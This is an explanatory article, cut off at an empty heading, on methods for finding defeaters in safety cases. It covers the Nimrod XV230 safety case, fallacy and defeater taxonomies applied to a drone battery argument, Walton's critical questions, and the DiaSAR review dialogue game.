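# How to Search for Defeaters in Safety Arguments: Checklists, Critical Questions, Guidewords, Review Sessions and Language Models

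## What is a defeater, and why does looking for one need a method?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies and armed forces write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft, often because a regulator requires them. Many authors call them assurance cases. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the argument.

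The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, a guide for the people who answer for British military aircraft, gives a short history of safety cases. Until 1974, British safety law consisted largely of detailed rules for each industry, which the authorities wrote in reaction to accidents. The Health and Safety at Work Act of that year set goals and left it to those who ran the work to show how they met them. In 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry led to regulations in 1992 that brought safety cases to the offshore industry. These changes were based on the idea that the people who operate a dangerous system understand it best, so they should have to explain why it is safe.

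The top level of a safety case is a claim, a statement put forward as true. Sub-claims support it, further sub-claims may support those, and evidence such as test results, measurements and training records supports the lowest ones. The step from sub-claims or evidence to the claim above them is an inference. In the Authority's worked example, the claim is that an aircrew is competent to carry out its tasks. The sub-claims are that the crew have qualified, that they have flown recently enough to stay current, and that someone assesses them periodically. Course reports and proof that the instructors were competent to instruct support the first sub-claim. The structure is roughly a tree, except that a single item, such as a flying logbook, can support several claims.

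*CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) uses part of a safety case for a small drone, including the claim that the drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission. Suppose the argument for that claim runs as follows, with invented figures. The battery monitor reads 90 per cent before take-off, so the battery is 90 per cent charged. Logs of earlier flights show that the route uses 60 per cent of a full battery. Since 90 is more than 60, the drone has enough charge.

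A doubt about this argument can be aimed at the claim, the evidence or the inference. A doubt about the claim gives a reason why it may be false. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, suggest a wind stronger than anticipated, which drains the battery faster. A doubt about the evidence gives a reason not to rely on it. Gohar and Lutz's own example is "unless the battery monitor is not calibrated". They attach it to the claim, but it casts doubt on the reading. The battery may be full, but the number on the display is no longer a good reason to think so. A doubt about the inference gives a reason why the conclusion may not follow even when the sub-claims are true. Suppose the logs come from flights with new batteries and today's battery is old. It is 90 per cent charged, and the route uses 60 per cent of a new battery, but if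 the old one has lost more than a third of its capacity, 90 per cent of it is less than 60 per cent of a new one. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) calls defeaters of claims rebutting, defeaters of evidence undermining and defeaters of inferences undercutting. Other authors use the names differently (Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, apply "undercutting" to inadequate evidence), so it is safer to say what the doubt is aimed at.

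Safety engineers at the University of York use a related term, assurance deficit, for a gap in knowledge that prevents full confidence in a claim. If nobody has measured how the drone's battery behaves in the cold, that is an assurance deficit. Someone who noticed the gap could write the defeater "Unless cold cuts the battery's capacity below what the route needs."

### Why reviewers miss doubts

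*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) acknowledges that all safety engineers already question whether their arguments are valid, so they often deal with defeaters only implicitly. The project behind it still ran a series of workshops to help identify defeaters.

Part of the trouble is that a safety case is written to show that a system is safe. Its writers therefore look for support, and people who do that tend to read doubtful results in the system's favour. Bloomfield and Rushby call this confirmation bias a natural concern with safety cases for that reason. They think competent outside reviewers are a good defence, but such reviewers usually come in only now and then, and mostly towards the end, when a serious doubt is expensive to resolve. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose article on the subject the Military Aviation Authority summarises, describes the "apologetic"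 safety case, in which the design is already final, a redesign would cost too much, and the writers put together the best argument they can from whatever evidence they have.

Assumptions cause a different difficulty because nobody wrote them down. The battery claim assumes that the battery stays attached to the drone. Gohar and colleagues list the battery coming loose in flight among their example defeaters, but a reviewer who checks the argument line by line won't find it mentioned. According to the Military Aviation Authority, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a regulator that has reviewed many real safety cases, lists implicit and unjustified assumptions among the faults of the poor ones.

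The defeaters people think of also depend on their background, so a battery engineer will think of worn cells and a pilot of wind. Gohar and colleagues add that practice differs between organisations. Some do a single round of defeater analysis and others return repeatedly to the riskiest parts, and their aims range from a broad survey of risks to adversarial testing. They argue that without a systematic process the exercise can become superficial. They base this on the literature and their own practice, and don't measure the effect.

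Gohar and Lutz give one small demonstration. They had listed 20 defeaters against the six claims in their battery fragment. They then asked GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, for more, and it produced five that they judged feasible and had not listed. One was a missed waypoint that the pilot had to return to, which lengthens the flight. The same team wrote the list and judged the additions, so the number five doesn't mean much on its own. But a missed waypoint is an ordinary problem, and people who knew the domain had left it out of a list about a single battery.

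### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and that a very hot air duct had ignited it.

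The Nimrod's safety case was drafted between 2001 and 2005, according to the executive summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The Military Aviation Authority's manual compares what the safety case stated with what was true of the aircraft. The last column below restates each discrepancy in the "unless" form of the battery example.

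| Statement in the safety case | State of the aircraft | The missing defeater |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the zone | The zone had neither | Unless no such system exists there |
| Crews use the hot-air duct only to start the engines | The duct ran routinely in flight, to feed extra air conditioning | Unless crews use the duct in flight |
| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition | Unless insulation is missing or worn |
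| A fuel coupling leaks about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 | Unless service records show more leaks |

None of these needed much ingenuity. Any crew member could have corrected the second row, and a mechanic could have corrected the fourth. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a lecture to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the aircraft's home base, had helped draw up the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed. Its writers assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. He described military safety cases in general as "self-fulfilling prophesies" because they argued that a platform was safe without examining why hazards might make it unsafe.

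Gohar and Lutz cite the crash as their example of confirmation bias, but that was not the only problem. The executive summary describes rushed work and a manufacturer that left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and deliberately kept the scale of this from its customer. The independent adviser signed the work off without having read any of the manufacturer's reports, a problem that a better checklist doesn't solve.

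The record also contains two kinds of failure, missing a doubt and wrongly settling one that had been found. Nobody working on the safety case identified the danger from the fuel valve just forward of the bay where the fire started, although crews had already seen fuel escape from that valve during refuelling and track back along the fuselage. The hazard from the hot duct was on the list, as number H73, but the manufacturer left it open and unclassified, and the project team later wrongly rated it "Tolerable". A method that only generates more doubts would have helped with the valve but might have done nothing about H73.

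### What a search technique has to settle

Much of the work on finding defeaters draws on a comparison by Bloomfield and Rushby, who write that defeaters are "rather like hazards for a critical system". Engineers of a dangerous system carry out a hazard analysis, a planned search for conditions that could lead to an accident, and keep a hazard log, which records each hazard and what became of it. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to search for defeaters in the same systematic and documented way, which is the reason for borrowing methods from hazard analysis. There is some dispute, though, about whether a defeater is really different from the cause of a hazard. The Nimrod safety case is also a reason for caution about the analogy, because it had a numbered list of hazards and was still flawed.

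Any technique for finding defeaters, whether a checklist or a language model, has to settle five things.

The first is where in the argument to look. A reviewer may go through the claims, the evidence or the inferences, and the choice affects what they find. Someone who checks only the evidence for the battery claim will test the monitor and may never think about the battery's age. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend making every inference deductive wherever possible, which means adding sub-claims until together they guarantee the claim above. In the drone argument, the author would then have to state that today's battery has the same capacity as the ones in the flight logs, and reviewers could question that claim.

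A search cue is any item that directs a reviewer's attention: an entry on a checklist, a question that belongs to a particular type of argument, or a guideword such as "less", which prompts the reviewer to consider whether the battery holds less charge than the monitor shows. Without cues, a reviewer relies on experience and what comes to mind. But cues can also narrow the search. The Military Aviation Authority warns, in its summary of Kelly, that familiar structures make it easy to keep thinking about issues already captured and to miss the ones nobody has identified.

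Judging by the Nimrod, who looks for defeaters matters at least as much. The search can be done by the people who wrote the argument, colleagues from another project, outside assessors, operators and maintainers, and now software. The Authority requires evidence that an aircraft's operators and maintainers took an effective part in developing its safety case. Kelly says a safety case needs one person skilled at building the argument and another skilled at attacking it, and that organisations often overlook the second.

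A technique also needs a rule for how reviewers record doubts. Some teams write the defeater into the argument, next to the claim it threatens, and others might leave it in the minutes of a meeting. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) argue in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* that sceptical debate is the best defence against confirmation bias, and they want parts of it written down for later developers and assessors. If engineers question a claim only in their heads, a later reader can't tell whether they examined it and found nothing or never examined it.

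It also matters who decides whether a doubt stands. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the approach of *Assurance 2.0* to the most capable AI models, treats a safety case as incomplete until somebody has refuted each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby also allow for changing the system or the argument so that the doubt no longer applies. For the battery monitor, a recent calibration record would refute the defeater, and adding a second, independent monitor would change the system. The operator might instead accept that the reading could be a few per cent out and fly with a larger reserve. Each of these can be reasonable, but whoever made the battery claim has an obvious interest in calling the doubt refuted.

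## What do general lists of fallacies and defeaters help a reviewer find?

The simplest search cue is an entry on a checklist that applies to any safety case. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) lists 33 fallacies, or errors of reasoning, for this purpose. Nearly twenty years later, Gohar and colleagues proposed a broader list with seven categories of defeater, one of which is fallacies.

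A reviewer can use either list in the same way:

1. Take one step of the argument, meaning one claim together with the sub-claims or evidence directly below it.
2. Pick the categories that could apply. A step without numbers can't contain a statistical error.
3. Go through the entries in those categories and ask of each one whether the step has that fault.
4. Write down each hit, with its place in the argument and the reason, and move on to the next step.

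A specific reason for doubting a claim is more useful than the name of a fallacy. If a reviewer writes only "unrepresentative sample" next to a claim, whoever has to answer it doesn't know where to start. They would know if the reviewer wrote "unless the logged flights all took place in still air". Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) say in *Defeater Cards* that people describe defeaters inconsistently and have no standard for documenting them, and they propose a structured record for each one.

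Covering every step also matters. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside review of a safety case written by the AI company Google DeepMind, recommends working through the entire argument. Two members of the review team each took a branch, considered the logic of every element in it, and then criticised the other's work. They listed the defeaters they found and marked them on the argument.

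### The 33 fallacies

Greenwell and colleagues had studied accidents, including one in which a warning system for low-flying aircraft failed, and suspected that faulty reasoning was common in safety arguments. To check, two of them read three public safety cases, which covered a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, a radioactive waste store in the Opalinus Clay rock formation in Switzerland, and a unified European air traffic system. They found fallacies in all three, though the two readers often flagged different ones.

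They then collected five general lists of fallacies, by the writers Damer, Curtis, Dowden, Pirie and Govier. The shortest had 32 entries and the longest, Dowden's, had 107. (Dowden's list has kept growing, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* now has 231 names.) Together the five had 339 entries, with many repeats. The authors removed entries for these reasons:

- 25 were emotional appeals, such as scare tactics, and 47 were malicious, such as the straw man. The authors assumed that safety arguments contain neither.
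- 48 were errors in formal logic. These occur in deductive arguments, which people can write in a formal language and have a machine check.
- 12 concerned cause and effect, which safety arguments rarely try to establish. The authors kept the mistake of inferring a cause from a correlation.
- 69 seemed unlikely for other reasons, and 34 differed only subtly from another entry.

That left 104 entries, which overlapped so much that they came down to 33.

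Some of these exclusions are debatable. The list omits wishful thinking, the argument that something is true because somebody wants it to be, on the grounds that nobody would put it in a safety case explicitly. That is probably right, but the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" shaped its safety case without appearing as a step in the argument, so a reviewer who looks only for explicit fallacies would miss it. The assumption of good faith also looks weaker after the Nimrod inquiry, which found that the manufacturer had deliberately hidden the number of open hazards from its customer, though an entry for the straw man wouldn't have caught that. The list also omits hasty generalisation, a conclusion drawn from too little evidence, because the definition was broad enough to cover most of the other entries, although one of the study's own readers had flagged it in a real safety case.

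Greenwell, Holloway and Knight also changed how the list is organised. Damer groups fallacies by what is wrong with them: irrelevant premises, faulty inference or insufficient evidence. The first version of the taxonomy, published under the same title in 2005, used this grouping. A reviewer would have needed to know what was wrong with an argument before knowing where in the list to look, and some fallacies fitted more than one group. The 2006 version therefore groups fallacies by the kind of argument they appear in, so a reviewer needs to know the eight groups but not all 33 entries. A reviewer who sees statistics goes to the mathematical fallacies, and one who sees a reference to a regulator or a standard goes to the fallacious appeals.

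The table gives one fallacy from each group. The drone examples are from Gohar and colleagues, and the other three from Greenwell and colleagues.

| Group (number of entries) | One fallacy in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning (2) | Circular argument: the claim reappears as its own premise | The battery won't fail if the battery works correctly |
| Diversionary arguments (2) | Irrelevant premise | The training of flight crews is well designed, because someone has specified various parts of it |
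| Fallacious appeals (6) | Appeal to improper authority | NASA has certified the drone (NASA doesn't certify drone airframes) |
| Mathematical fallacies (5) | Pseudo-precision: treating a figure as more exact than it is | Gusts of 17.9 metres per second are safe, because the limit is 18 |
| Unsupported assertions (3) | Arguing from ignorance: no evidence against a claim counts as evidence for it | There are no other hazards, because no evidence of any exists |
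| Anecdotal arguments (5) | False dichotomy: two options when there are more | Communications will either work or not (they may work except at a crucial moment) |
| Omission of key evidence (5) | Fallacious composition: what holds for the parts holds for the whole | Each region's airspace is safe, so the whole airspace is safe |
| Linguistic fallacies (5) | Vagueness | Use a battery fresh off the charger (after how long a charge?) |

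The airspace example is a good one because every sub-claim in it can be true. Controllers in each region may follow the safety rules, but aircraft pass from one region to the next, and the argument had no sub-claim about the handover. Both readers flagged this omission. Adding the missing sub-claim can repair the argument, which is why the paper classes the flaw as omitted evidence.

Arguing from ignorance is a fallacy, but it is legitimate to cite a search that found no hazards if the search was thorough. In the waste store's safety case, one of the two readers marked a passage as this fallacy, and both later agreed that the reasoning was sound. So the reviewer has to judge whether a search was thorough enough, which a definition of the fallacy won't settle.

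Omitted evidence also includes ignoring available counter-evidence, which means not addressing existing evidence against the claim. The Nimrod's fuel couplings are a good example, since service records contradicted the leak rate in the safety case. Another entry in this category is oversimplification, which means citing results from a model without showing that the model matches the real system. For example, a simulated drone flight might assume that the air is always still.

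### The fallacy list applied to the battery claim

The battery argument has three steps: the monitor's reading (90 per cent), the route's consumption in the flight logs (60 per cent of a full battery), and the comparison of the two.

In the first step a reviewer would find an unsupported assertion, because the argument assumes without evidence that the monitor is accurate. This leads to the defeater "unless the battery monitor is not calibrated". If the author replies that the monitor has never shown a fault, the reviewer can ask whether anybody has looked for one, for example by measuring the same battery with a second instrument. If nobody has, the reply is an argument from ignorance.

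The second step relies on data, so the mathematical group applies. Three flights would be an insufficient sample. Thirty flights on calm summer days would be an unrepresentative sample if today is cold and windy.

The arithmetic in the third step uses "per cent" in two senses, which is equivocation, one of the fallacies in the linguistic group. One sense refers to today's battery and the other to the batteries in the logs, and today's may be old while those were new. A reviewer can find this without knowing anything about batteries, by asking whether "full battery" means the same thing in both places. Somebody would have to measure today's battery to find out how much the difference matters. "Complete its mission" is ambiguous too, because it may or may not include the flight home.

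Checking for pseudo-precision doesn't find a useful problem here. The monitor's figure is probably not accurate to within one per cent, but the 30-point margin is large enough that this doesn't matter. If the route used 88 per cent, pseudo-precision would be the first thing to check.

A list that has nothing to do with drones produced a fair number of doubts, but they all concern things the argument already mentions. No entry would make a reviewer think that the battery could come loose in flight, or that the pilot could miss a waypoint and have to go back for it. "Omission of key evidence" covers both in a sense, since the argument has no evidence about how the battery is fastened, but a reviewer would have to think of the fastening before noticing that the evidence is missing.

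### Seven categories of defeater

Gohar and colleagues built their taxonomy from doubts that people had already recorded. They searched three databases for papers from 2004 to 2024 and kept only those that contained defeaters, which excluded many papers with partial safety cases. They also followed citations and added safety arguments that their own team had written for small drones. This gave them six safety arguments from ten papers. Two team members independently labeled each distinct defeater, and the team then merged overlapping labels until it agreed on seven categories.

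The table's third column paraphrases one of their examples for each category. Several of these examples concern other parts of a drone's safety case. The last column gives a doubt of the same kind about the battery argument.

| Category | What belongs in it | Example from Gohar and colleagues | Applied to the battery argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | Errors of reasoning | The drone flew successfully before, so every part of it works | Unless "full battery" means a new battery in the logs and an old one today |
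| Contextual | Faults, human errors, wrong settings, failures of monitoring, the environment | Unless interference stops the battery level from reaching the ground station | Unless the pilot miscalculates how long the mission will take |
| Evidence validity | Tests, data or measurements that don't support what people conclude from them | Unless the tests of maximum wind speed left out turbulent winds | Unless the drone carried a lighter load on the logged flights |
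| Requirements engineering | Missing, incorrect, ambiguous, outdated or inconsistent requirements | Unless the radio's published range takes no account of tall trees or buildings | Unless nobody specified that the charge must also cover the flight home |
| Structural | Weaknesses in the design, such as a lack of backups | Unless a short circuit damages the transmitter and there is no spare | Unless the motors share the battery with a heater that uses more in winter |
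| Adversarial | Deliberate interference | Unless someone jams the communications | Unless someone jams the navigation signal and the drone flies further than planned |
| Uncertainty | Gaps in knowledge, randomness, things nobody has thought of | Unless random turbulence makes the drone fail to avoid an obstacle | Unless cold cuts the battery's capacity below what the route needs |

These categories cover much of what the fallacy list misses. The table includes the pilot, the weather, the hardware and a hostile outsider, none of which is a flaw in reasoning. A reviewer who reads "physical faults" next to a claim about a battery has a reasonable chance of thinking that the battery might come loose. The reviewer is less likely to think of the missed waypoint. It would come under "human error", but the reviewer would still have to think of a pilot who turns back.

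Reviewers also need to adapt the examples to the claim they are reviewing. Interference that hides the battery level from the ground station is not a defeater of the claim that the drone has enough charge, because it does not reduce the charge. Gohar and colleagues use it against a wider claim, that the battery will be adequate considering its charge, its health and the monitoring. A reviewer of the narrower claim could note the interference elsewhere, because a pilot who can't see the battery level gets no warning of a low battery.

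The team then tried the taxonomy on a safety case it was developing for a system that decides whether a small drone may fly, based on the mission, the weather and the operator's qualifications. The top claim is that the drone can safely complete its mission in the given conditions. The paper illustrates the categories with defeaters for the battery, wind, ground station and obstacle detection. It doesn't report how many defeaters the team found, how long the search took, or how many the team would have found without the taxonomy. The trial shows that the categories can be filled with plausible doubts about a drone, but it is weak evidence that they would work as well for a railway, because the same people wrote the taxonomy, some of its source material and the test case.

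The two lists treat fallacies differently. Gohar and colleagues credit the 2006 paper with the groups relevance, acceptability and sufficiency, which that paper had abandoned. Their 18 fallacies include hasty generalisation and drawing the wrong conclusion, both of which the 2006 paper excluded. The eight groups are easier for a reviewer to work with, for the reason given in the 2006 paper, and a reviewer can use them inside the first of the seven categories.

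### Four kinds of uncertainty

The last category in the table borrows from a wider literature on uncertainty. Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues at York University in Toronto surveyed that literature in *A PRISMA-driven systematic mapping study on system assurance weakeners* (2023). They use "weakener" for anything that reduces confidence in a safety case, including deficits, fallacies and defeaters. They derived four kinds of weakener from 39 studies published between 2012 and 2023.

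Aleatory uncertainty is natural variation, such as gusts of wind that drain the drone's battery faster on some flights than others. Epistemic uncertainty is a gap in knowledge that somebody could fill, such as how this battery behaves in the cold. Ontological uncertainty means that the people who modelled the system are completely unaware of something important in it. The survey regards this as unavoidable for autonomous systems in open environments. Argument uncertainty is doubt about whether the reasoning and evidence support the conclusion. The fallacies, including the equivocation over "per cent", belong in this last category.

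The four kinds are more useful for deciding what to do about a doubt than for finding one. Variation calls for a larger margin, a gap in knowledge calls for a measurement, and flawed reasoning may only need a better argument. The fourth kind, ontological uncertainty, is awkward because a reviewer can't be specific about it. Gohar and colleagues give the example "an unforeseen phenomenon causes the system to misidentify obstacles". That doubt could be raised about any claim for any system, and no evidence would refute it.

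The terms also vary between papers. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues call epistemic uncertainty the "unknown unknowns", while Gohar and colleagues call it the "known unknowns" and reserve "unknown unknowns" for ontological uncertainty. The second usage fits the battery example better, since a reviewer who writes down that the effect of cold is unmeasured knows about the gap. Reviewers who use the same term differently may record the same doubt in different places.

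### Limits of general lists

Overlap between categories is partly the same sort of problem. Gohar and colleagues class a monitor with the wrong settings as a contextual defeater, but it also undermines a piece of evidence, and they acknowledge that their categories are not always separable. Labels can be hard to apply even for the people who chose them. Their example of the gambler's fallacy is someone calling a drone safe because its last 100 flights went well. The gambler's fallacy is usually the belief that independent past events change the odds of the next one, as when a roulette player expects red after a run of black. A hundred good flights are real evidence of safety, but not enough, so hasty generalisation would be a better label.

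Overlap between entries does little harm while a reviewer is looking for doubts, because a doubt that fits two entries has two chances of being noticed. It causes trouble later, when a team counts its defeaters or when two labels imply different repairs. Greenwell and colleagues had the second problem in mind when they abandoned Damer's groups. An author should delete an irrelevant premise but add more evidence when the evidence is insufficient, so a step with both labels leaves the author unsure which to do.

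Long lists also take a lot of work to apply. The tables in Gohar and colleagues' paper contain 18 fallacies and 20 other kinds of defeater. Testing all 38 against the three steps of the battery argument would take 114 checks, most of them pointless, and a full safety case has far more than three steps. A reviewer can avoid most of this work by choosing categories first, but will miss every entry in a category they wrongly rule out.

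A list drawn from published safety cases is also limited to what their authors and critics thought of. Few safety cases are public. Greenwell and colleagues found eight safety arguments and picked three that non-experts could follow. Six is a small base for a general taxonomy of defeaters. The adversarial category has one entry, malicious intent, and Gohar and colleagues refer readers to specialised taxonomies of attacks on machine learning for detail. They recognise that analysts who stick to fixed categories may become less creative about new kinds of defeater, and they offer the taxonomy as a guide to adapt. This is sensible advice, but a tired reviewer filling in a form may not follow it.

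Neither paper tests whether its list helps people find more problems. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and engineers would mark fallacious arguments, and Gohar and colleagues left user studies for future work.

A reviewer who uses the fallacy list is also limited to judging the form of an argument, and adding entries to the list would not change this. Greenwell and colleagues acknowledged this, saying they were examining the arguments and not the safety of the systems. Finding a fallacy doesn't show that a claim is false, and an argument with no fallacy can still contain a false claim. The Nimrod's safety case, for example, described fire protection in a zone that had none. The claim was relevant and in plain language. The list might have led a careful reviewer to ask for evidence, but only someone who knew the aircraft or went and looked could have told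 them that the claim was false.

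## How does the type of argument tell a reviewer what to ask?

People who write safety arguments reuse a fairly small number of forms, such as citing an expert, extrapolating from past records, or dividing a system into parts and dealing with each in turn. Each form has its own weak points, so a reviewer who recognises the form knows some of the questions to ask before suspecting any particular flaw.

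The philosopher Douglas Walton called such a form an argumentation scheme and attached a set of critical questions to each one. An argument that fits a scheme is provisionally acceptable, but an unfavourable answer to a critical question defeats it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, count about 30 schemes in Walton's book on the subject and describe critical questions as defeaters customised to each scheme.

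### Argument from expert opinion

The battery argument relies on comparing the charge in today's battery with consumption measured on new batteries. Suppose its author answers the doubt about age by quoting an engineer at the manufacturer, who says that this model keeps at least 80 per cent of its capacity for 300 charges. The drone's battery has had 200. A 90 per cent charge would then be at least 72 per cent of a new battery's capacity, which is more than the 60 per cent the route uses.

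Yuan and Kelly (2011), in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, reproduce Walton's scheme for this kind of argument:

- Major premise: source E is an expert in a subject domain D, and proposition A belongs to that domain.
- Minor premise: E asserts that A is true.
- Conclusion: it is plausible that A is true.

Here E is the engineer, D is batteries and A is the figure of 80 per cent over 300 charges. Walton gives six critical questions. The last column of the table shows possible unfavourable answers in this case.

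| Question | What it asks | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is E as an expert source? | Unless the engineer joined the company last month |
| Field | Is E an expert in the field that A is in? | Unless she designs chargers and has never studied how cells age |
| Opinion | What did E assert that implies A? | Unless she was describing slow discharge, and a drone discharges its battery fast |
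| Trustworthiness | Is E personally reliable as a source? | Unless she has exaggerated figures to customers before |
| Consistency | Does A agree with what other experts assert? | Unless other battery specialists report faster ageing |
| Backup evidence | Does E have evidence for the assertion? | Unless 80 per cent is a design target that nobody has tested |

A reviewer asks the six questions in turn and writes each unfavourable answer as an "unless" sentence. Often nobody in the room knows the answer to a question. This missing knowledge is an assurance deficit, and somebody has to ask the engineer to find out whether there is a defeater.

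The questions test more than the argument's evidence. An unfavourable answer to the field question undermines the major premise, and an unfavourable answer to the opinion question undermines the minor premise. Both premises can be true even when the answer to the consistency question is unfavourable, because a real expert may have given the figure while other experts have good reasons to think it is wrong.

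The fallacy list in the previous section includes appeals to improper authority, but a reviewer would use that entry only if they already thought something was improper about this engineer. Yuan and Kelly add that many instances of traditional fallacies look like good arguments, so a reviewer who relies on the label may reject sound reasoning. They also point out that reviewers check for fallacies after an argument is written, whereas an author can use a scheme while writing it. An author who has seen the backup question would ask the engineer for her test data during the first phone call.

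### Ten schemes for safety engineering

Few people had connected this work with safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of safety or assurance cases in more than 1,000 articles from the journal *Argumentation*, and they name Yuan and Kelly as the exception on the engineering side. Yuan and Kelly took ten forms of argument from the literature on computer system safety, several of them from Kelly's doctoral thesis, and wrote 25 critical questions for them, all of which the table paraphrases. A fault tree is a diagram that works back from a hazard to the failures that could cause it.

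| Scheme | The argument | Critical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard avoidance | Engineers have addressed every identified hazard, so the system is acceptably safe | Is the list of hazards complete? Is each entry accurate? Are the controls adequate? |
| Functional decomposition | Each safety-related function is safe and they don't interact dangerously, so the system is safe | Is the list of functions complete? |
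| Probabilistic fault tree | The tree gives the hazard a probability of p, so its probability is p | Does the tree represent the causes accurately? Are the root causes independent? Are their probabilities accurate? Does historical evidence agree? |
| Historical data | An event was rare in the past, so it will be rare | Is the source credible? Do other sources agree? Does the number justify the label, such as "improbable"? Does the past represent the future? Has anything changed? |
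| Formal verification | A mathematical proof shows that a component meets its safety specification, so it does | Did the analysts do the verification properly? |
| Verification testing | Tests show that a component meets its safety specification, so it does | How rigorous are the tests? Did the testers carry them out properly? |
| Validation testing | Tests under operating conditions show that the system is safe, so it is | Do the conditions reflect real use? Are the results statistically significant? Did the testers carry them out properly? |
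| Diverse evidence | Several items of evidence each support the claim, so it is true | Are the items independent of each other? |
| Redundancy | The system has duplicates of a component, so the component is reliable | Is the specification they share correct? Does each duplicate have a different design? |
| Development process | The team followed a standard process, so it did the work properly | Does the process suit this situation? Are the developers experienced enough? Were they short of time or money? |

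Yuan and Kelly match some of the questions to accidents. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, and its computer-controlled brakes did not work for about nine seconds. To prevent braking in the air, the system blocked the brakes until both wheels were down, but crosswinds had tilted the plane and it landed on one wheel. It ran off the end of the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire. Yuan and Kelly call this an undiscovered hazard, so it falls under the completeness question for hazard avoidance. The launch failure of the Ariane 5 rocket falls under redundancy, because the backup software was a copy of the main software and behaved in exactly the same way.

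They go into most detail on the Nimrod. In their account, the safety case rated a fuel leak "Improbable" because in-service data put its probability between one in a million and one in ten million. This is an argument from historical data, and they match each of the five questions to a point in Haddon-Cave's report. The incident database might not have captured every minor leak, and maintenance staff disputed the leak rate. Haddon-Cave warned that quantitative risk assessment is no substitute for engineering judgement, and that the fact that an event has not happened does not guarantee that it won't. The Royal Air Force had also modified the aircraft for in-flight refuelling, which changed what the old data could show.

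Yuan and Kelly conclude that asking these questions might have prevented the accident. That is possible, but they wrote the questions after reading the inquiry's report, so it isn't surprising that the questions fit the accident well. The question about other sources would have helped only if the reviewer had asked the mechanics.

The drone's flight logs are historical data too. The question about the source leads a reviewer to ask whether the logs include flights that the pilot cut short because the battery was low. If they don't, the figure of 60 per cent leaves out the worst cases. The question about changes covers any made to the drone since the logs began, such as a heavier camera or new propellers. If the operator responds by fitting a second battery, the argument also becomes one from redundancy. The question about different designs then applies, because two batteries of the same model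 will both lose capacity in the cold.

The scheme for formal verification has only one question because it concludes only that the system meets its specification. Yuan and Kelly write that a proof doesn't show the final system to be safe, because the specification may be wrong, as it was for the brakes at Warsaw. That doubt belongs to the next step of the argument, from "meets its specification" to "safe", and a reviewer has to notice that this step needs its own questions. Yuan and Kelly did not test their questions on reviewers.

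### Review as a dialogue with rules

Critical questions tell a reviewer what to ask, but they do not oblige anyone to answer. *Computer-assisted safety argument review*, which reports later work at the University of York, addresses this problem with a dialogue game, an idea borrowed from the study of argument. A dialogue game is a set of rules for who may make which move and how each move changes a record of the participants' commitments. Five existing games had drawbacks for safety reviews, such as long rules, specialised vocabulary or too little room for requests for information, so the York researchers combined parts of them into a new one.

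The game has a proposer and a reviewer, who have different moves. First the proposer lays out the argument as claims, evidence, assumptions and so on. The reviewer then has six moves:

- A question, which the proposer answers with yes or no: is today's battery the same model as those in the logs?
- A request for clarification: does the mission include the flight home?
- A challenge, which asks why something is true: why does the monitor's reading show the real charge?
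- A counter-argument: the drone landed early last week with a low battery, so the charge is not enough.
- A resolution demand, when two of the proposer's statements seem to conflict: the battery has lost a fifth of its capacity, yet 90 per cent of it counts as 90 per cent of a new one.
- A comment, for anything else. Participants in the trials strongly suggested adding this.

The proposer can answer a challenge with a justification or a new claim, or withdraw the challenged statement, but must respond to every open criticism before the turn ends. The reviewer and proposer take turns until the reviewer accepts or rejects the argument or the proposer gives up. DiaSAR, software built at York, enforces the rules, marks each criticism on the diagram of the argument, and records the whole exchange so that later readers can see the outcome of each criticism.

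The trials of this software were small and mostly tested usability. Four safety engineers and two specialists in human–computer interaction tried the first prototype. For the third version, two safety engineers each spent about an hour playing both roles and finished their tasks without difficulty. Two interaction specialists then gave it an average of 4.3 on a usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 5. Users also noticed a gap in the rules. When a proposer withdrew a statement, the software did not highlight the claims that had depended on it, so a reviewer could win a point and still miss its consequences for the rest of the argument.

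Nobody counted how many defeaters reviewers found with or without the software. The York researchers acknowledge that their rules don't guarantee good criticism, which depends largely on the participants' skill. They planned to add critical questions to the tool, along with software that spots common fallacies. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) took up fallacy detection by translating arguments into formal logic.

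### The side condition of a building block

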